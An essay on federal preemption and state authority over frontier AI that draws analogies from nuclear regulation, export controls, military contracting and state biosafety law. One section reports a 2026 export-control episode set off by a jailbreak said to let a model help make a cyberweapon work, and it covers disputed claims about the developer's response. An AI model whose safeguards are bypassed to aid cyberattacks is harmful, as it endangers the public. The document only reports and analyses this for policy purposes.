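In 1959 Congress added section 274 to the Act, which lets the federal regulator hand some of its work to a state. The governor asks for an agreement, and the state must show that its program is adequate and is compatible with the federal one. The state can then license and inspect radioactive materials in places such as hospitals, universities and factories. The federal regulator keeps control of reactors, imports and exports, and disposal at sea. Section 274 also leaves states free to regulate nuclear activities for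 reasons other than radiation safety.

*Indiana Gains Oversight of Radioactive Materials* (Hale, 2026) reports that Indiana became the 41st agreement state on September 30, 2026, and took over 213 licenses. Governor Mike Braun said the agreement could bring more reliable and affordable power, though the NRC keeps authority over nuclear power plants. The NRC (2026) estimates that before Indiana joined, agreement states already oversaw 14,916 of the country's 16,740 materials licenses, about 89 percent.

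States therefore do most of the day-to-day licensing in a field often described as exclusively federal, but the NRC periodically reviews their programs and can take the authority back. Congress could create a similar arrangement for AI, under which California might audit developers against a federal standard. The arrangement would fit AI imperfectly because people can use a model anywhere, while a hospital's radiation source stays in one building.

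### Minnesota's radiation limits

Northern States Power built a reactor at Monticello, Minnesota, under a federal license that limited how much radioactivity the reactor could release. The state then issued a pollution permit with much stricter limits. In *Northern States Power v. Minnesota* (1971), a federal appeals court held that the Atomic Energy Act preempted the state's limits, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision the next year without an opinion.

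The Act did not expressly bar states from setting stricter limits than the federal ones. The appeals court inferred that bar mainly from the 1959 amendment, which let states take over the regulation of hospitals and laboratories by agreement but kept reactors under the federal regulator. The court concluded that Congress must have meant to keep states out of reactor safety altogether.

In 1977, Congress returned some of this power to the states by amending the Clean Air Act to let them set stricter limits on radioactive air pollution, unless the NRC finds that a state's limit would endanger the public. Congress has therefore both reduced and expanded state authority, each time through legislation.

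### California's moratorium on new plants

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven way to permanently dispose of their most dangerous waste. Utilities sued. The state argued that its concern was money. If a plant ran out of room to store its used fuel, it might have to shut down, and customers would pay for both the idle plant and its replacement.

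The Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The unanimous result surprised many observers, according to Tarlock's *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (1983). The Court held that federal law occupied the whole field of nuclear safety, except for limited powers that Congress had expressly given the states. A moratorium based on safety would therefore have been void, but the Court accepted that California's had an economic purpose, and economic regulation of electricity had always belonged to the states.

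The Court declined to search for a hidden motive because legislators vote for many reasons, and a state that wanted no nuclear plants could refuse to build them on economic grounds anyway.

The closest parallel in AI is a state or county that refuses a new data center because it would raise electricity prices. Frazier's obstruction doctrine would treat such bans as unlawful interference with a national technology. The nuclear precedent suggests they are lawful, since California could refuse a reactor that federal officials wanted built and considered safe. A refusal hinders AI less than nuclear power, though, because a developer can usually train its model in another state.

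### Damages and whistleblowers

Karen Silkwood worked at Kerr-McGee's plutonium plant in Oklahoma. In November 1974, tests found plutonium on her body and in her apartment. She died in a car crash days later, and her father sued the company on behalf of her estate. A jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others.

In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that federal law did not bar a $10 million punitive damages award against Kerr-McGee for unsafe conduct, rejecting the company's argument that the award amounted to state safety regulation. The majority reasoned that Congress had assumed injured people could use state law when it passed the Price-Anderson Act, and found no sign that it meant to exclude punitive damages. The majority acknowledged some "tension" in letting a jury punish a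 company for conduct that the state could not regulate directly, but thought Congress had chosen to accept it. In 1988 Congress barred punitive damages in cases where the federal government might have to pay them.

Employees who report dangers also kept their state-law protection. Vera English, a laboratory technician at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, lost her job after complaining about contamination. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Supreme Court unanimously let her sue under state law for emotional distress. It held that a state law falls within the field reserved to the federal government only if it has a "direct and substantial effect" on decisions about radiation safety by the people who build or run nuclear facilities, and that a lawsuit over one employee's treatment had too remote an effect.

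### Virginia's uranium and the question of motive

The largest known uranium deposit in the United States lies under private land in southern Virginia. The state has banned uranium mining since the 1980s. A company that wanted to mine the deposit argued that Virginia's real worry was radiation from milling, the later step that extracts uranium from the ore and leaves radioactive waste. Federal law regulates milling and its waste but not mining on private land. Virginia's mining ban also prevented milling, because it left no ore to mill.

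The Trump administration supported the company, but the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining by six votes to three in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019). The majority split evenly over whether judges should consider why a state passed a law. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Kavanaugh, thought courts should usually look at what a state regulates, not why. He argued that if motive decided cases, two states could pass identical laws and only one might survive because of what some legislators had said. Roll Call's *Virginia wins uranium mining ban battle in Supreme Court* (2019) quotes his view that judges must respect "not only what Congress wrote but, as importantly, what it didn't write".

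Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, agreed that federal law did not cover mining. She thought Gorsuch's warnings against examining a state's motives went further than the case required, since a state's purpose could still matter when the state regulated something that federal law did cover. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting with Justices Breyer and Alito, argued that a state must not use a ban on a related activity to control a subject it is barred from regulating, and that looking only at the text of a state's law would make evasion easy.

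Hammond (2019) concluded in *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted* that the justices' approaches to legislative purpose were in flux. Justice Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ginsburg after her death in 2020, so the majority's even split over motive may not hold in a future case.

### Radioactive water at Indian Point

The Indian Point nuclear plant, north of New York City, shut down its last reactor in 2021. Holtec, the company dismantling it, planned to release treated water into the Hudson River. The water contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that is impractical to remove. Holtec estimated that the releases would give people a radiation dose of about a thousandth of the federal safety limit.

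In 2023 New York banned such releases from plants being dismantled. One of the sponsors had cited health risks in an earlier bill, but the final law mentioned only property values and the local economy, because the sponsors were relying on California's victory in 1983. New York then defended the law in court partly by arguing that the water was safe.

A federal judge struck down the ban in September 2025. In *Holtec International v. The State of New York*, Karas (2025) nonetheless decided the question of purpose for the state, calling it "a close call". He contrasted New York's sponsors with Vermont legislators, who had tried to close a plant for safety reasons while hiding those reasons from the courts. One of the Vermont legislators had suggested, "let's find another word for safety". Karas did not think New York's economic purpose became a safety purpose because fear of radiation might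 lower house prices on the Hudson.

The law failed because of its effect on decisions about radiation safety. It banned a disposal method that federal rules allowed, so Holtec would have to choose another, such as storing the water in tanks or shipping it elsewhere. Karas held that this effect was direct and substantial, even if every alternative was safe. A clause limiting the ban to whatever federal law did not preempt did not save the law, and the similar clause in SB 53 may not save that law either.

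New York appealed in October 2025, and the Second Circuit had not heard oral argument as of late June 2026, according to Engineering News-Record's *Holtec's Indian Point Nuclear Plant Cleanup Awaits Crucial Water Release Verdict*. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the 1983 decision, since a ban on new reactors affects what utilities build even more than a ban on one way to dispose of water. The difference is that California's ban stopped new plants from being built, whereas New York told the owner of a federally licensed plant how to handle its radioactive material.

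Massachusetts has so far had more success against a similar Holtec plan at the closed Pilgrim plant. *Pilgrim nuclear plant loses appeal on releasing radioactive water* (Barnes, 2026) reported in September that the company had lost its appeal over releases into Cape Cod Bay. Massachusetts relied on a law that protects its coastal waters from industrial waste in general, which makes the law's purpose easier to defend. But the law also blocks one way of disposing of radioactive water, so Holtec could try the argument that succeeded in New York.

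### How Shoreham stayed closed

The Long Island Lighting Company finished the Shoreham nuclear plant in the 1980s at a cost of more than $5 billion. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC began requiring plants to have a workable emergency plan before they could run at full power. Such a plan normally depends on local police, roads and schools.

In February 1983 Suffolk County concluded that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the plant in an emergency. It refused to take part in planning, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The company proposed to use its own employees to direct traffic, but a New York court ruled in 1985 that a private company could not exercise the government's police powers.

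Federal courts accepted the county's refusal to help because no federal law required it to, but they did not let the county obstruct others. When Suffolk made it a crime for anyone to play the part of county officials in an emergency drill, a federal judge blocked the law. Later Supreme Court decisions strengthened the legal basis for such refusals. In a 1992 case about radioactive waste, the Court held that Congress may not order states to carry out a federal program.

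The NRC eventually got around the refusal by deciding it could assume that local officials would respond in a real emergency, whatever they said beforehand. It granted Shoreham a full-power license in April 1989, but by then the company had agreed to give up the plant. New York took it over for one dollar and let the company raise its electricity rates. Shoreham never sold any power commercially.

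The county could not have set a radiation limit for Shoreham, but its refusal to take part in emergency planning delayed the plant for years and made a settlement attractive. States have less leverage of this kind over AI, because a developer can release a model without local officials' help and no federal rule requires a local emergency plan first.

### Nuclear power and frontier AI compared

| | Nuclear power | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
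|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and its amendments | No comparable safety statute; several bills |
| Licensing agency | NRC, with inspectors at each plant | None created by statute; CAISI tests models |
| Liability scheme | Required insurance and a shared fund of about $16 billion; state law decides most claims | No special scheme; mainly ordinary state law |
| State powers left | Cost of and need for new plants, land use, many materials by agreement, stricter air limits, emergency planning | General police power, within constitutional limits |

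The biggest gap between AI and nuclear power is that AI has no federal agency comparable to the NRC. Fu and Phillips-Robins consider CAISI the right place to start building federal expertise, but in 2025 they judged it well behind the British AI Security Institute in technical capacity. CAISI can find that a model is dangerous, but it has no licensing power like the NRC's.

Copying the nuclear system might also disappoint the companies that want federal control because they expect lighter rules. Critics say the NRC delays new reactors far more than safety requires. A single federal AI regulator could cause similar delays, and companies could not avoid them by moving to another state.

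### Would SB 53 survive a nuclear-style AI law?

If Congress created an NRC-style agency to license frontier models, and courts read the new law as they have read the Atomic Energy Act, a state ban on releasing dangerous models would be preempted, as Minnesota's radiation limits were. SB 53's requirement to write and follow a safety framework would probably be preempted too, because its purpose is safety and it affects how developers manage their most dangerous models. It is less clear whether incident reporting requirements would be preempted, since a report after the event need not change what a developer does beforehand.

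State whistleblower protections would have a good chance of surviving federal preemption under *English*. Injured people could cite *Silkwood* to keep their state lawsuits, but only if Congress had again assumed that such lawsuits would continue. A state could still turn down a data center to protect its electricity customers.

California openly says that SB 53 protects residents from danger. This helps the state under foreign-affairs law, because safety is a traditional state responsibility. Under a nuclear-style statute, the same explanation would count in favor of preemption, and California would do better if it could point to an economic purpose.

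### Federal primacy without a statute

The nuclear cases strongly support the view that Congress may take over regulating the safety of a dangerous technology, but they give much less support to Frazier's claim that states must stay out even while Congress has done nothing. In each case, the judges asked what Congress had put into the Atomic Energy Act. No judge held that the danger of radiation, or its connection with weapons, excluded the states by itself.

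Virginia's ban on uranium mining is a hard case for Frazier's view. Uranium is the raw material of nuclear weapons, and the federal government told the Supreme Court that the ban should be struck down. The ban survived because Congress had not regulated mining on private land. If judges would not extend a detailed federal statute to an activity closely related to the ones it regulates, they have even less reason to infer a ban on state AI laws when there is no federal statute to infer it from.

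Radium is highly radioactive, and in the 1920s it killed factory workers who painted it on watch dials. The Atomic Energy Act did not cover it for decades, so regulating it fell mainly to the states. Their rules were uneven, which is a fair argument for federal control, but the states had the power to make them. In 2005 Congress brought many radium sources under the NRC.

States also have laws against weapons of mass destruction. California makes it a crime to possess nuclear or radiological material for use as a weapon, even though defense against a nuclear attack is a federal job. The state law does not license reactors or set radiation limits, so it can operate alongside the federal system.

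Supporters of exclusive federal authority could reply that the comparison should start in 1946, when Congress recognized that a new technology was too dangerous to leave to anyone else. But the federal government had invented the atomic bomb and already owned the factories, and Congress still thought it needed a statute to make federal authority exclusive. Frontier AI, by contrast, was developed by private companies, which own the leading models.

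Minnesota lost even though no clause in the Atomic Energy Act expressly barred its radiation limits. If Congress created a detailed licensing system for AI without mentioning the states, a court could again infer that they were not allowed to regulate. States that wanted to keep their own safety rules would therefore need Congress to preserve them expressly.

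## Export controls, military use and federal contracts

Federal authority over AI is strongest in exports and military use. Congress has passed a broad export statute, and the Constitution gives the federal government control of the army, the navy and decisions about war. No state could license exports or tell the Air Force which model to use. But the companies that export models and supply the military also serve ordinary customers, and these federal powers do not automatically cover the rest of their business.

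### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export statutes, it has no expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules.

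An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, which gives a code to each controlled type of equipment, software or technology. The code and the destination largely determine whether the exporter needs a license. A company might be able to ship a chip to Britain without a license but need one to send the same chip to China. The exporter must also check the buyer and the purpose, because the Bureau of Industry and Security can require a license for particular companies or for uses such as weapons programs, even if the item is not on the list.

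Sharing knowledge can count as an export too. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to colleagues who are US citizens or permanent residents.

BIS usually publishes its rules, but the U.S. Code lets it notify a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a license. The bureau does this through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and is normally confidential.

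### From chips to model weights

For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied export controls to AI mainly by restricting chips. In October 2022 it limited sales to China of the advanced processors used to train large models. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS has also applied controls through private letters, including one to Nvidia in 2025 about chips for China. Export controls suit chips fairly well because chips are physical goods that have to cross a border.

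In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the export control list. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53, but left out those whose weights were already public. If both had taken effect, a developer could have obeyed the two together, because the federal rule governed where it could send its weights and the state law governed what it told the public about the model's dangers.

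The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply. Officials promised a replacement, but its form was unclear, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Commerce Department therefore had no control-list entry written for model weights when it turned to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

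### The June 2026 directive

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter. The letter required a license before any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, could access Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

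The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones.

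The government never published evidence that would settle this. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the office that assesses models.

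On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted partners, including American organizations that defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

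The letter was a poor tool for preventing a catastrophe inside the United States because its restrictions did not target Americans who might use Fable 5 to plan an attack. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users. If the company had been able to check citizenship reliably, it might have cut off foreign users such as hospitals and left American criminals with access.

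Export controls would have helped even less if Anthropic had published the weights. As Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of a model once its weights are published, so officials have to look for another chokepoint.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce cited two legal grounds. A section of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation requires a license for items that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it finds no precedent for using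 that regulation to restrict every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

It was also unclear whether anything had been exported. When a customer in Toronto sends a prompt and receives an answer, the weights stay on a server in the United States. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power. The bill was still pending in June.

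Commerce could reply that access slowly transfers the technology, because a foreign company can train its own model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to reverse-engineering a program from its object code, the form that a computer runs. Reverse-engineering is also possible but laborious, and the deemed-export rule does not cover object code.

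Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so working attack code written by a model might qualify. This could justify controls on dangerous answers, but the June letter covered the models as a whole. To defend such a broad restriction, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not keep those answers from foreigners.

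Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", a category that another statute largely protects from presidential trade restrictions. The U.S. Code generally bars using the 2018 Act to get around that protection. Commerce dropped the license requirement a week after Legion sued.

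These doubts matter to the states. If Commerce had no power to restrict remote access, its letter could not override a state rule on that subject, however serious the security concern.

### Objections to the process

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency review and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act the next month.

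Kessler testified in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. He said such letters do not need the sign-offs that license applications do (S&P Global, 2026). The 2018 Act also exempts export decisions from most of the statute that normally requires public comment on new rules and that lets companies challenge agencies in court. A company can still argue that an order exceeded the law or violated the Constitution, but such a case is harder to win, and the company's product may be offline in the meantime.

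Some critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out one company, and that officials could end the speculation by explaining the threat and how a developer could remove it. Because the letter is secret, the public cannot tell whether the government acted for security reasons or in retaliation.

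The letter also gave companies a reason to cooperate with the government before releasing a model. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for sharing new models with federal agencies. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called the letter the kind of mandatory preclearance the order had ruled out. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

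In August, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress concluded in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amounted to licensing without a statute. He accepted that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but his main objection was that the president could use unpublished standards to favor some companies and punish others. The framework was still secret two months later. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists several unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

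"De facto licensing" fairly describes the pressure on developers, but not their legal obligations. A developer that released a model without asking would not break the executive order, and to act against it, BIS would have to rely again on its doubtful theory about remote access. This matters for preemption because a statutory license could displace a conflicting state rule, whereas a company would struggle to persuade a court that SB 53 obstructed a voluntary standard that the government refused to publish.

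### Why states cannot regulate the armed forces

The federal government's position is much more secure when it uses AI for its own military operations. Article I, section 10 keeps states out of war except in emergencies, and courts have long prevented them from interfering with the army in smaller ways. In 1872, for example, the Supreme Court held that a Wisconsin court official could not order the army to release a young recruit who had enlisted without his father's consent.

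A doctrine called intergovernmental immunity also prevents states from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against it. Maryland fined a postal driver for not having a state license, but the Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 1920 because the state had no authority to decide who was qualified to carry the mail. By the same reasoning, California could not make the Army publish a safety framework for a model the Army had trained itself, or fine an officer for using a model the state had not approved.

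A private contractor does not share this immunity just because it works for the government. During the Second World War, Pennsylvania set minimum prices for milk, and a dairy that supplied an army camp argued that the rule interfered with Congress's power to support armies. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1943 because Congress had not exempted military suppliers. Twenty years later, the Court blocked California's minimum prices for certain military milk purchases because federal law by then required competitive buying.

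States have less power to regulate when their rules determine whether federal work can happen at all. In 1956 the Supreme Court held that Arkansas could not require a state license from a contractor the federal government had chosen to build facilities at an Air Force base. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit ruled against California's ban on private detention centers, which prevented federal immigration authorities from using contractors. Both decisions would help a developer challenge a state licensing requirement that stopped it from delivering a model to the Pentagon. They would help much less against SB 53, which does not let California veto a federal purchase.

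### Boyle and the terms of a contract

Federal contracts can also block lawsuits under state law. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot sued the manufacturer after his son drowned in a crash. He argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the military contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that state law could not make a company pay for a design choice that the government had made.

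The protection applies only if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers the supplier knew of. A stock product generally does not qualify.

For AI, the result would depend on what the government had ordered. If the Navy commissioned a model for disposing of bombs and specified that it must answer questions about explosives, someone hurt by one of those answers might be unable to sue the developer, provided the developer could show that it had followed the specifications and warned the Navy of the danger. The developer would have little protection if the Navy had bought the same model as everyone else.

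*Boyle* also gives the example of a government order for an air conditioner that specifies only its cooling power. A state can still require the manufacturer to add a safety feature, because the company can satisfy both the contract and the state requirement. Similarly, a contract that specifies how well a model must analyze satellite images does not conflict with SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework, unless the contract makes the framework's contents secret.

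The U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend this defense in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016, a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, carried out a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The Army blamed Fluor mainly for poor supervision, and an injured soldier, Winston Hencely, sued the company under South Carolina law. A lower court held that federal law barred the suit because it arose from wartime operations.

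The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the suit could continue, because the military had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct at issue. Fluor, with the government's support, had argued that the Constitution's structure implicitly barred such suits. Justice Thomas rejected that argument for the majority, writing that the grant of war powers had never barred all lawsuits connected with war. Congress could bar such suits by statute, as it has for suits against contractors that tested nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026).

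*Hencely* is a serious obstacle to Frazier's claim of exclusive federal authority. If the war powers do not by themselves bar a state-law suit over a bombing on an American base in a war zone, they are unlikely to bar a disclosure rule for a company in San Francisco. Supporters of exclusive authority can point out that Fluor had allegedly disobeyed the military, which weakened the conflict with federal policy. They can also cite Justice Alito's dissent, which argued that the war powers prevent state law from applying to combat-related operations. But most of a frontier developer's work is unrelated to combat, so even his view would leave much of SB 53 intact.

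### Who sets the terms for military use

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its product. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to keep terms barring their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon moved to label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant to keep a supplier out of military systems, and Anthropic challenged the move in court.

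Federal officials can reject a company's terms and buy from someone else, and a company can normally decline to sell. Federal law determines whether the government may then punish the company for refusing. Congress could resolve the larger dispute by deciding which military uses of AI to allow, but a state could not. If California required all developers to include a ban on autonomous weapons in their federal contracts, it would be regulating the armed forces through their suppliers, and a court would almost certainly strike the requirement down.

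A neutral safety rule might still affect what the military can buy. If California required all models sold in the state to refuse requests to plan a cyberattack, the commercial version of a model might be useless to Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. The developer could build a separate version to federal specifications. Under reasoning like that in *Boyle*, California could not apply its rule to that version, but it could still apply the rule to the version sold to everyone else.

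### When export rules and state safety rules collide

A California company that makes missile parts needs federal permission to ship them abroad, but it also has to follow the state's pollution and workplace-safety laws. Similarly, the June letter restricted who could use Fable 5 but did not set rules for what Anthropic had to test, publish or report at home. While the letter was in force, Anthropic could keep foreigners off the model and still follow its published safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents to California.

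The Illinois law could conflict with federal export controls over who sees technical information. If an audit team included a British engineer on a work visa, showing that person controlled technical documents could be a deemed export. The company could ask BIS for a license or choose an auditor with other staff. It would be unable to obey both governments only if Illinois insisted on that engineer and BIS refused the license.

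A state requirement for foreign testing could cause a similar problem. Anthropic let Britain's AI Security Institute test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Under the June letter, Anthropic would have needed a license to give the institute's British staff further access. If a state had made continued testing by the institute a condition of offering the model, Anthropic would have had to stop offering it there or wait for federal permission.

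Export rules generally do not cover information that anyone can read, which reduces the conflict between those rules and state laws that require publication. Classified information is still restricted, but SB 53 already lets companies remove it from public documents. A state law that required developers to publish their model weights would be much harder to reconcile with federal controls, because it would make the models available to every country at once.

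Some state laws govern who can use a service rather than how safe it is. California's main civil-rights law for businesses forbids discrimination by citizenship or immigration status. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality and had cut off only foreign users, a student from India living in Los Angeles might have complained under that law. The law makes an exception for some discrimination that federal law requires, and a valid federal order would override it anyway, so the student's best argument would be that the Commerce Department had no authority to issue the order.

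Anthropic's promises to Lutnick could also conflict with state law. If a protocol under that arrangement required the company to keep a dangerous incident secret, while SB 53 required it to report the incident to California, the company could not assume that its promise came first. A valid license condition would have the force of federal law, but an informal commitment might not, and it is unclear whether such a commitment would count as a federal contract under California's clause on contracts.

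A state order blocking a model would not directly contradict a BIS export license, because the license permits a sale but does not require one, so the developer could comply with both by not selling. The developer would have a stronger case for preemption if the Pentagon had a contract requiring delivery of the model by a set date.

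## State powers over dangerous biology, epidemics and cybersecurity

States quarantine people during epidemics, Florida bans some of the riskiest research on viruses, and New York tells banks how to secure their computers. Federal rules cover parts of each subject, and Congress has usually let states regulate the rest. Yet much of the case for exclusive federal authority, including Frazier's, assumes that biological and cyber dangers are already federal matters.

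### Quarantine and vaccination

During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated. A pastor named Henning Jacobson refused, and a court fined him $5. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fine 7–2 based on the police power, which it said allows states to pass quarantine laws and "health laws of every description".

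Defenders of state AI laws should use *Jacobson* carefully. Jacobson argued that the order violated his personal liberty, not that only Congress could require vaccination, so the U.S. Supreme Court did not have to decide whether that power belonged to the state or the federal government. The Court also said the state's power covers laws that do not "by their necessary operation affect the people of other States". A vaccination order in Cambridge easily meets that description, but a rule about a model with users in every state may not. But the Court has since upheld state laws with large effects in other states, including California's pork law.

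An earlier case is more relevant to federalism. Louisiana's board of health refused to let a French steamship land its passengers near New Orleans, although they were healthy. The ship's owner argued that this violated treaties and interfered with Congress's power over foreign commerce. In 1902 the Supreme Court ruled for Louisiana, holding that state quarantine laws were valid until Congress displaced them.

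Congress has since given federal health officials power to detain people who might carry certain diseases into the country or across state lines. The same statute leaves state rules in force unless they conflict with how federal officials use that power. Constitutional Law Reporter's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* describes how New York and New Jersey imposed mandatory quarantines during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. The rules were stricter than federal guidance for health workers returning from West Africa. The White House objected but did not override the governors.

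### Gaps in federal laboratory law

Federal control of dangerous research is also incomplete. The United States has no overarching law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus. Laboratories must register with the government to keep any of these, and the FBI checks the people who will handle them. The main federal safety manual for other biological laboratories is only guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*.

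For most other research, the federal government relies on its power as a funder. In July 2026 the White House approved a policy that bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). Such research could, for example, make a virus spread more easily or help it resist vaccines. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must set up a review body and attest that their proposals do not include the banned research (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026).

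A privately funded company is largely outside this system unless it handles a listed pathogen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to develop a strategy for research done without federal money. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* noted that the November 1, 2025, deadline had passed.

The Florida Senate's *Enhanced potential pandemic pathogen research prohibited* (2023) goes further and bans research that is reasonably likely to make a highly contagious, highly virulent pathogen by enhancing its ability to spread or cause disease. The ban applies to everyone in the state, whoever funds the work, but exempts research funded or conducted before May 11, 2023. The state health department can ask a court to stop violations but may have trouble finding them, because only researchers who apply for state or local funding have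 to disclose such work.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1488* (2025) would have addressed that weakness by requiring anyone planning research on potential pandemic pathogens to report it at least 90 days beforehand, whether or not the state funded it. Legislators in Wisconsin and Michigan have proposed bans on such research. MichBio, a Michigan industry group, objected in *Prohibition of Pathogen Gain of Function Legislation Re-Introduced* that a broad ban could block useful medicine, since some gene therapies use modified viruses. A carelessly worded federal ban would cause the same problem in every state.

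Local governments sometimes find dangers that federal agencies have missed. In December 2022, a city code inspector in Reedley, California, discovered that a company called Prestige Biotech was storing pathogens in an unlicensed laboratory. In June 2023, the San Carlos City Council voted 3–2 to ban laboratories at the two highest biosafety levels, according to a commentary in CalMatters (2023). Those levels cover work on agents that can cause serious or fatal disease. The city had no power to ban such laboratories in neighboring towns.

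### Cambridge's recombinant DNA ordinance

Cambridge again became a test of local health powers in 1976. Harvard wanted to build a facility for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had issued safety guidelines, but these bound only researchers with federal funding.

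After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 in July for a three-month moratorium. It covered only experiments that required one of the two highest levels of containment under the NIH guidelines, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also set up a citizen board to study the risks and later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

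The citizens' board recommended letting the research continue under special rules, and the council adopted its proposals in February 1977 (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). Even Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had wanted a ban, voted for the ordinance. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* went beyond the federal guidelines, for example by requiring institutions to write a manual of all their procedures for the research.

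Congress was considering national rules at the same time. One dispute over the 1977 bills was whether federal law should override stricter local laws, as many scientists and universities wanted. Senator Edward Kennedy dropped his bill that September, and Congress passed none of the bills. Gizmodo Australia writes that the federal debate lost momentum, while the Cambridge ordinance remains in force.

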